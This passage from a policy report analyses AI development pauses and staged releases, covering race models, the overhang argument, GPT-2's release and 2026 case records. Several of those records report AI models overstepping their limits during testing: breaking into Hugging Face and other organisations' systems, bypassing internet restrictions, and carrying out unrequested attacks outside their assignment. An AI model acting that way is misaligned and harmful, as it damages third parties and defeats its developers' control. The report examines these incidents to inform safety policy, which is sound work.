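The other assumption is that the danger ends everywhere once either country completes the takeoff period, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to protect everybody. For a coordinated pause of 24 months, dropping this assumption raises the probability of catastrophe from 7% to 79%, because the second country still has to go through its own dangerous period.

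The lead also shrinks if both sides pause while their computing power grows. A country that secretly resumed would need 8.6 months to catch up after a one-year coordinated pause, and 5.7 months after a two-year pause.

### Whether the leader would want to pause

A pause that would lower risk may still be against the developer's interest. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known model of this problem. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The winning team's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity.

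Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing to another team is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

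Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which teams know their own capability or everybody's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, adding teams or giving them more information usually makes the race more dangerous, but not always. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, while one that knows nothing is cautious because it may be well ahead. If capability matters much more than corner-cutting (μ = 10) and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak. At low enmity, making every team's capability public can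 be safer than letting each team know only its own.

The teams choose once and can't respond to each other, which is a serious limitation for studying pauses. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Safety advances at a steady rate, more slowly than a racing firm does. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

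In this model, one possible pattern is a one-sided pause, in which the leader races to a chosen distance beyond safety, then stops until either safety or its rival catches up, while the follower races throughout. Only the leader's pause can lower the hazard, because the hazard depends only on the more advanced firm. Fudenberg and Koh find that this pattern can last if the hazard is high enough. At low hazards both firms race. At intermediate hazards both may race or the leader may pause, depending on what each expects the other to do.

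If firms can hide their latest systems for a while, a pause becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks it can build a larger lead before its rival notices. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, but the difference comes from whether firms can react. Knowing that a rival is close tempts a firm to hurry, but stopping is easier when the firm knows that its rival has stopped and would notice if the firm started again.

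Two models of competition between countries disagree even more sharply. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), every player suffers the same loss from a catastrophe whoever causes it, so that loss doesn't affect the choice between waiting and going ahead, and everybody races however terrible the outcome would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead finds a threshold of risk for each country above which it would pause even if its rival kept racing. The results depend on whether a country's own pause changes the chance of catastrophe. A country gains nothing by pausing if its rival would cause the same disaster anyway, but if pausing makes disaster less likely, a bad enough disaster outweighs the fear of losing the race.

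Gan, who also developed the ceiling model, quantifies the loss from racing in a third paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In the model, three competing laboratories complete the takeoff period in 18 months. A common rule designed to maximise their joint payoff would extend it to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way. The 18-month figure is an assumption, because Gan adjusted how strongly the laboratories respond to the prize until they raced at that speed.

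### The overhang argument

The objection discussed so far is that competitors could overtake a developer that pauses. The overhang argument instead holds that a pause could make later development more dangerous. It has five premises.

1. Chips, and perhaps better algorithms, accumulate during the pause while nobody uses them to train stronger models.
2. Developers put them to use as soon as the pause ends.
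3. Capability therefore rises faster than it would have done without the pause.
4. A faster rise is more dangerous, for example because testers and safety researchers have less time at each step.
5. The added danger is greater than the danger that the pause removed.

How long a pause delays takeoff depends heavily on whether chips and algorithms keep improving during it. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months whatever the developer does. A 12-month pause at the start delays the end of the takeoff period by only 5.2 months, because takeoff then takes about 11 months instead of 18. If computing power stopped growing during the pause, the developer would resume with what it had before, so takeoff would still take 18 months and end a full year late.

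A pause on training large models would also let know-how build up if researchers remained free to improve training methods. Even safety research may have this effect. In one version of Gan's model, a fifth of the computing power used for safety also advances capability. A 12-month pause devoted to safety then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 49 percentage points, instead of 55 without this spillover.

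A faster rise in capability may not be more dangerous. In the ceiling model, step hazard depends on how far capability moves, not how fast, so moving quickly through the later levels means less time with dangerous models. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points because capability climbs faster afterwards. The pause raises the probability if it starts after month 12.8. Gan acknowledges that the early benefit could disappear if hazard rises more than in proportion to speed, which is what people who worry about overhang have in mind. Nobody has measured how hazard depends on speed.

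A developer can avoid a jump when a pause ends by resuming at its original pace and using the extra chips for safety or for customers. Competition makes this hard to rely on, because each developer has a reason to move as fast as its chips allow. The argument is therefore strongest against a pause that every developer joins without agreeing how fast to restart. The AI Futures Project's warning, as Gan reports it, concerns computing power left unused under an international agreement. If only the leader pauses, its competitors keep using their chips, and only the leader builds up a stockpile.

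### How large the leads are

The lag and lead used above are the AI Futures Project's judgments about the United States and its closest rival. Opinions differ on what such a lead allows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants development to slow down but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) replies that the American lead over China is larger than Amodei suggests and that the worry about authoritarian states is not a strong objection on its own. Neither supports his view with a measurement of the lead.

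The models offer even less on the other two gaps that matter. Gan's model of a race among three laboratories omits one laboratory's lead over another, which a developer would need to know when deciding whether to pause alone. His models also lack a separate figure for developers that publish their weights. That figure would be the limit on how long a pause could keep a dangerous ability from the public. Amodei says that Anthropic has given up "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission, but does not say how many months that was.

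Better data on test scores would only partly fill the gap. Scores can show the lag, which is the time a follower takes to match a score after the leader first achieves it, but the length of a safe pause depends on the lead. Under the simple formula above, a six-month lag corresponds to a lead of six months if the follower copies nothing and 18 months if it gets 94% of its progress from copying. Public scores also leave out systems that developers still use only internally.

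Among the other inputs, the growth of computing power has some empirical support. Gan cites research finding that the computing power used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, although he applies this rate to all of a developer's chips. The probability of catastrophe is a matter of opinion. The scenario uses 75%, while Gan cites a forecasting group's estimate of 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. The even split between state and step hazard is an assumption, as are the enmity between teams and the amount of safety knowledge that carries over to stronger models.

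The most important unmeasured quantity is safety productivity, which is how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. Even a rough lower bound would be valuable. In Gan's scenario, a regulator who can rule out only values below 69% of the central one must withhold 13% of five years' service from customers to guarantee both the ceiling and the deadline. If the regulator could rule out everything below the central value, withholding 4.1% would be enough.

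## Case records of staged release, from GPT-2 to 2026

OpenAI's 2019 release of the language model GPT-2 is the usual early example of a staged release, and OpenAI meant it to serve as an example. Other groups had released larger language models by the last stage, but OpenAI kept to its plan to give the field a complete test case. The staged releases of 2026 involve far more capable models, and the main worry has moved from fake news to attacks on software.

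### GPT-2, February to November 2019

GPT-2 continues any text that a user gives it. OpenAI trained four versions with different numbers of parameters, or weights. It released the smallest first because it feared that people would use the larger versions, which write more coherently, to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media.

| 2019 | Parameters | Published at the same time |
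|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and a blog post on GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, for training detectors |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the release and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | The code of a detector and an updated report |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives OpenAI's account of those nine months. Research groups at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin agreed to study the model before its full release. Under the template contract, a partner had to update OpenAI every four weeks and show it any paper 30 days before submitting the paper to a publisher. OpenAI could block a paper only on safety grounds.

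At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. In their first study, a person picked the most readable three or four of every 20 outputs. Readers found the stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions, the figure was about 75%, statistically similar to that for real New York Times articles. A follow-up study skipped this selection, which brought it closer to how a spammer would use the model. The credibility scores were 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. Readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

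OpenAI treated the small gap in score between the 774-million-parameter version and the largest version, 0.19 points, as a reason to release the largest. That comparison was sensible for a single step, since the 774-million version was already public. But a developer that always compares a new model with its own last release can approve every step in a long series, however large the total change becomes. The largest version scored 0.84 points higher than the May version.

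The results on detection were less encouraging. A simple detector was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest version but only 74% on text from the largest, where guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's best detector reached about 95% on the largest version, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in real use would probably need 99.9% or more. If one post in 100 is machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of text would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human-written ones in every 10,000, so 84% of its flags would be wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, about 9% would be wrong.

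The Middlebury group trained GPT-2 further on texts from four extremist ideologies and found that the model could produce consistent propaganda for each. An existing detector missed most of this output, although it almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated.

The lack of visible misuse reassured OpenAI most. Its staff monitored public forums where people had previously organised disinformation or harassment. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly by people with little technical understanding, but no working code. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the talk to press coverage in February, and it had declined by mid-May. They acknowledge that such monitoring would miss state agencies and sophisticated criminals.

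OpenAI had said in August that it planned to release the largest version within a few months, but that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million version could change this. It did not say which findings would be enough. In the same post, it said the credibility research had made it generally more cautious about releasing language models, and it announced the release of the third version. So OpenAI made a decision between steps, but none of its findings altered the sequence, and outsiders could not know what would have altered it.

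By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Later that month, at least two months before OpenAI's final release, two master's students at Brown University published their own copy of the largest version. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of rented computing and stresses that the students had no previous experience in language modelling. Their copy performed similarly to OpenAI's on most of the texts they used for comparison. OpenAI had also withheld its training data, so the students assembled a substitute. It still had close to 500,000 downloads a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also replicated the model but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers.

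The delay therefore kept a model of this size from the general public for about six months rather than nine. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that staged release mainly affects people with low or moderate skills, and that continued secrecy could not work because motivated groups would replicate the model. They recommended better methods for weighing risks against benefits before publication, shared arrangements for analysing risk, and more communication between laboratories. OpenAI had been largely unable to find out how far the replication efforts had progressed, and the Brown students had tried several times, without success, to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions.

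### Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which let about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software use its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws. The public had no access to the model. Anthropic reported at the launch that the model had found several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, and combined them so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. The kernel's maintainers had already fixed the flaws.

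Anthropic chose the partners and decided when to admit more. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, reported that the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its browser Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6. This is the closest the programme comes to a controlled comparison, but the two versions contain different code, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

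Anthropic itself used the model to look for flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. The model flagged 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as severe as the model had rated them.

Anthropic learned that handling flaws now took longer than finding them. People had to reproduce each flaw, check that nobody had already fixed it, write to the maintainers and wait for a repair. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

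This affected the next step. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It said the programme's support would gradually shift from finding flaws to repairing them and distributing the repairs.

General release was a separate decision. In both updates, Anthropic said this would require safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, but it gave no test by which outsiders could tell when it had them. On 2 June it said that it had not yet developed such safeguards and knew of no other developer that had. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) followed on 9 June. Fable 5, a related model, went on general release that month, but a US government order then forced Anthropic to take both models offline. Either something must have changed in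 the week after 2 June, or Anthropic must have judged that Fable 5 needed less protection, and a published test would have shown which.

### The June 2026 executive order and GPT-5.6

Also on 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes three main parts. The order strengthens the cybersecurity of federal systems and critical infrastructure, sets up a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before a release, and directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing existing law.

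Under the voluntary part, a developer may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May because of concerns that the order would make American companies less competitive. Technology executives had already gathered at the White House by then, according to Cooper, Cease and colleagues' *New AI Executive Order* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that the final order gave several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency, a 60-day deadline for their work.

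In late June, well before those 60 days were over, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The review described in the order lets the government see a model early. This request went further by giving the government control over which customers could use the model.

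OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, to "a small group of trusted partners" (quoted in Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number at around 20 organisations. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that the administration approved customers case by case, by criteria that remained unclear. It also reports that the administration wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could get the models.

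The preview lasted 13 days. The White House cleared the models after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, according to an Axios report cited in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). The public launch followed on 9 July. It is much less clear what the tests found or whether OpenAI changed anything because of them. If the reported reason is right, the delay was meant to give the government time for its own tests, and the partners' experience may have had little to do with the decision to end it. In any case, twenty organisations could have revealed little about rare failures in two weeks.

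### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI staged the release of its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, by function as well as by user. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. The rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) promised access for paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions, and OpenAI plans to widen that group through a programme called Daybreak.

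Staging by function resembles the regulatory sandbox in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, in which low-damage uses go ahead while high-damage ones wait. The delay then harms most customers much less. But the restriction depends on the filters that enforce it, because every user queries a model that has the dangerous skills. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The institute reported these figures on 28 September, more than three weeks after the rollout began, so outsiders could not use them to judge the first step when it happened.

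Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026) reports that Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September with restricted initial access. This meant that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all restricted initial access to a leading model within a six-month period. Argon's release is too recent to add evidence about what restricting initial access achieves.

### Whether defenders got a head start

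Project Glasswing is the only one of these cases with enough published numbers to test whether early access gives defenders a head start. The figures below cover open-source projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the May figures from Anthropic's public dashboard, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
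|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share known to be patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched doubled, but the number still open tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no more. The actual backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because Anthropic misses some unannounced repairs and some of the reports were mistaken.

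An outside check suggests that the published numbers are unreliable in other ways. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws nearly five months into the project. He counted 202 fixed flaws, while the dashboard showed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%.

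Garrity also calculates that only 0.8% of the project's 26,153 findings had led to a fix. That comparison is too harsh, because the total seems to count what the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls candidates, which are all suspected flaws before anyone has checked them, and some may not be real. The share of reported flaws that had been patched is a fairer measure, but it was also low.

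Some of the flaws would have been fixed without the project. Garrity found 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck describes another case, in which the security company AISLE had discovered a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

The commercial partners may have done much better, since a company can repair its own code without writing to volunteers. But in May Anthropic gave an exact number of repairs only for Mozilla, so we can't calculate a repair rate for the 10,000 serious flaws that the partners found. Anthropic's other evidence on company code comes from Claude Security, a product that used the publicly available model Claude Opus 4.7. Customers patched over 2,100 flaws with it in three weeks. This is encouraging for defenders, but it also means that they could make a good deal of progress without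 early access. The benefit of the limited stage is therefore only what Mythos Preview added beyond the public models.

The stages were also short compared with the time that repairs take.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 preview | 13 days |
| Average time to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview | 2 weeks |
| Start of Glasswing to general release of Fable 5 | At most 12 weeks |
| Usual wait before publishing an unrepaired flaw | 90 days |
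| GPT-2's announcement to a public copy of the largest version | About 6 months |
| Anthropic's forecast, in June 2026, for many rivals to match Mythos Preview | 6 to 12 months |

The GPT-5.6 preview gave software companies less time before the model's public release than they take, on average, to patch a serious flaw. Their customers would then have had to install the patch. The stage before Fable 5 was long enough for a typical repair but shorter than the 90 days that researchers conventionally give maintainers before publishing a flaw. Commey's formula for the race between defenders and adversaries, with his illustrative baseline rates, gives defenders an 8% chance of finishing in time in a 13-day window and about 40% in a 12-week window.

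Mythos Preview itself stayed restricted after June, so the time defenders have to prepare for its full abilities depends on when competitors match them. If Anthropic's forecast is right, many other companies will have similar models between December 2026 and June 2027, 8 to 14 months after Glasswing began. That would be a useful head start for a company that patches within weeks. But if open-source projects kept patching at the pace of the past summer, most of the reported flaws in their software would still be unpatched.

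Reporting a flaw can also help attackers if its details become public before users have installed the patch, so Anthropic waits about 45 days after a patch is released before publishing them. But a head start in finding flaws does little to help an organisation that takes a year to update its machines.

### The attacks that did not happen

The head start is meant to reduce successful attacks, but the evidence on whether it does is the hardest to interpret. On the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Garrity discussed VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026. Publicly recorded software flaws had risen steeply, while the number that attackers were known to exploit was not growing year on year.

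A supporter of limited release could see this as a success, because defenders found many more flaws and attackers did not benefit. Garrity sees it as a sign of hype. Attackers may also have already had more flaws than they needed, in which case neither the new models nor the restrictions on them would have made much difference so soon. The flat line is consistent with all three explanations. The increase in recorded flaws is also hard to interpret. Epoch AI, which studied disclosures by 21 large software organisations, considers it almost certain that easier discovery explains some of the increase but allows for other causes. An early count by VulnCheck found 40 public flaw records that credited Anthropic's researchers, only one of which named Glasswing.

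Separating these accounts would require knowing how many attacks there would have been if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Comparing attacks on the partners' software with attacks on other software would not give that number, because Anthropic chose partners whose software was especially important, which is also the software attackers most want to break.

Anthropic could have run a fairer test in June if it had had more suitable applicants than places. It could have admitted some of them by lottery and compared their repair times and break-ins with those of the organisations still waiting. The comparison would have shown whether early access makes an organisation safer, but not how it affects the whole internet, since a repair to shared software protects both groups.

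The GPT-2 record has the same gap. OpenAI saw almost no misuse of the smaller versions and inferred that the largest would be safe enough to release. But it might have seen just as little misuse if the larger versions had been public from February.

### Objections to choosing who goes first

Limited stages give an advantage to large firms. For most of the organisations that joined Glasswing in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, a standard that few small companies would meet. Anthropic justifies this by arguing that repairing widely used software protects everyone who relies on it. This is a good argument where software is shared, but partners also get private benefits. Mythos Preview helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, which did not benefit the bank's competitors.

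*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early users. Outside auditors who depend on a developer for early access may hesitate to publish unflattering results for fear of losing it. A board could protect them, but it would not remove the trade-off that Solaiman and colleagues noted with GPT-2, that every additional partner makes a leak or theft more likely.

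A second complaint is that limited access shuts out most defenders. Anthropic largely concedes this. It expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, and Glasswing's roughly 200 partners are at most 0.2% of that. In response, Anthropic has scanned open-source code for maintainers, shared its scanning tools with qualifying security teams, and let verified security professionals use its public models without some of the usual restrictions.

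How much the excluded defenders lose depends on what limits their work. Volunteer maintainers who already have more reports than they can handle would gain little from a model that is better at finding flaws, though they might gain from one that writes good patches. A company with idle security staff and its own code loses more, because it could use the model immediately.

OpenAI complied with the government over the GPT-5.6 preview but publicly raised a further objection, that a government was choosing a private company's customers. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* quotes the company's statement that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, companies, cyber defenders and foreign partners. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as the quickest way to a broad release, and The Information reports that OpenAI's chief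 executive, Sam Altman, gave staff the same explanation.

The case for government involvement is that intelligence agencies know things about hostile states that a company does not, and that a company eager to sell its model is a poor judge of when to wait. Neither point justifies the unclear criteria for approving customers. If officials decide case by case without published criteria, a rejected company can't tell whether it failed a security test or lacked political connections.

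OpenAI described its participation as voluntary. Fortune (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, which disputed the government's order but had to take its models offline. However, the request to OpenAI came in the same month as that order, so it would have been difficult to refuse.

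## Case records of paused training and postponed release in 2026

Choosing who first uses a finished model does not reduce the risks of training it. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their own training and testing, and both put releases on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the pause OpenAI announced in August was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

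The table relies mainly on the two companies' statements. Inference means running a trained model, and red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

| Measure | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Exit criterion | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training pause announced 18 August | Hugging Face break-in; signs of critical cyber ability in Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Research that met new security rules | Two weeks, no dates given | Safer research environments and wider monitoring; no threshold | METR and Redwood Research studied the break-in, not the pause |
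| OpenAI, largest planned run | The same | That reinforcement-learning run | Smaller runs and tests | At least 10 days, to 28 August | More evidence of alignment; no threshold | None known |
| OpenAI, September pause | A model gained limited internet access on 20 September | Training, evaluation and inference with tools for the most capable models | Apparently, service to customers | 11 days by OpenAI's count | Gap confirmed closed; more red-teaming done | None known |
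| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | Public release planned for October | Unclear | Open-ended from 28 September | None known | None known |
| Anthropic, summer halt | Apparently, break-ins disclosed on 30 July | External cyber tests and higher-risk training environments | Other training; releases | Several weeks | None known | None known |
| Anthropic, next model | No incident; time for security and alignment | Pretraining, moved from November to January | Safety and security work | At least six weeks | Anthropic satisfied with its progress | Evaluators work inside the company; no published check known |
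| Anthropic, general release | Safeguards must keep pace with models | General release of new frontier models | Internal use | Open-ended, announced 30 November | Better detection of misuse | As above |

### OpenAI in July and August

In July, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One was an unreleased research prototype, which OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted, according to its *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026). OpenAI had never intended to release the prototype, so only its own researchers lost access.

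OpenAI also stopped running its strongest models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It restored a restricted form of code execution fairly quickly, then decided workload by workload what could resume. OpenAI gives its account of this period in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026).

On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" cyber level. It decided to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its safety framework required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports, citing a White House official, that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

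OpenAI added in its statement of 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen and red-team its research environments and to extend its monitoring. The company gave no dates for the pause but described it in the past tense, so it had probably ended before the public heard about it.

Without dates, it is hard to tell what caused the pause. Fortune notes that OpenAI's framework committed it to pausing development at the Critical level, and the company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. On that account, OpenAI paused because of its written commitment. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates OpenAI's first halt to July, before the finding about Astra. If that halt was the two-week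 training pause, the finding can't have triggered it, and the break-in is the likelier cause. Condon may instead mean the earlier stop on running models with tools.

OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer, until 28 August according to its *Path to Astra*. Meanwhile, it used smaller runs to study how models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. This resembles a staged release inside the company, with the size of the training run growing instead of the number of users. It has a similar weakness, because a small run may not reveal behaviour that appears only in a large one.

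Many other workloads stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) mentions those involving Astra and cyber research. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which is sensible if a pause is meant to let safety research catch up.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused training again after an incident in September, and press reports differ on the date. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's incident report, gives 20 September.

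OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, a post of 23 October, settles the date the pause began. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the post as giving 1 October for the restart, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause began on 20 September. The other date may be a typo that left out the zero in "20".

However, the 11 days may overstate how long most of the work stopped. On 20 September OpenAI stopped only the training run in which the incident happened. It later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models. Condon reports that OpenAI made this decision on 25 September, a few hours after it disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on US government websites. If that is right, the wider pause lasted about six days. OpenAI decided not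 to resume training the affected model.

This pause had the clearest exit criteria of the seven measures. OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap in its controls and do additional red-teaming. An outsider with enough access could check the first condition, but the second is vaguer because any amount of extra red-teaming would meet it. In a separate statement, OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident" in its additional safeguards, which leaves the decision entirely to its own judgment. It also expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

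On 28 September, while this pause was still in force, news outlets reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes this to the model not reliably staying within its authorised scope. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns.

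This is withheld access rather than a pause because there is no known condition for trying again. It is also better evidence than the GPT-2 case that tests can affect a release, since the findings stopped a release that was only weeks away.

### Anthropic's summer halt and its winter delay

Anthropic's first halt also followed break-ins during testing. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, the company disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Releases continued, and 9to5Mac reported a new model on 1 September in *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (2026).

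Anthropic had sounded more confident in mid-August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), published on 19 August, reports Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. If Anthropic's own pause of several weeks ran up to the end of August, it had already paused some training when it made that claim. The claim and the pause are compatible if Anthropic blamed the design of the tests rather than the models, but the Axios article would have given readers the impression that only OpenAI needed to stop anything.

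On 30 November, Amodei announced the longer delay, which moved the start of pretraining for Anthropic's next model from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

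Amodei, who opposes a general pause, says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He presents the six weeks as a slowdown, but they meet the definition of a pause for this one activity.

In Gan's risk-ceiling model, a pause must begin before the danger exceeds the limit, so a developer that waits for an incident may pause too late. Delaying a run before anything goes wrong reduces this risk, but a precautionary delay has no obvious end. OpenAI could check whether it had repaired a particular gap, while Anthropic has to decide when security and alignment in general are good enough.

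Anthropic also put the general release of new frontier models on hold, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article that mocks Amodei's proposals, says the condition for release is better detection of misuse. This is clearer than a general promise of safety, but it lacks a numerical threshold, such as the share of misuse attempts the company must catch.

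### Models that stay inside the company

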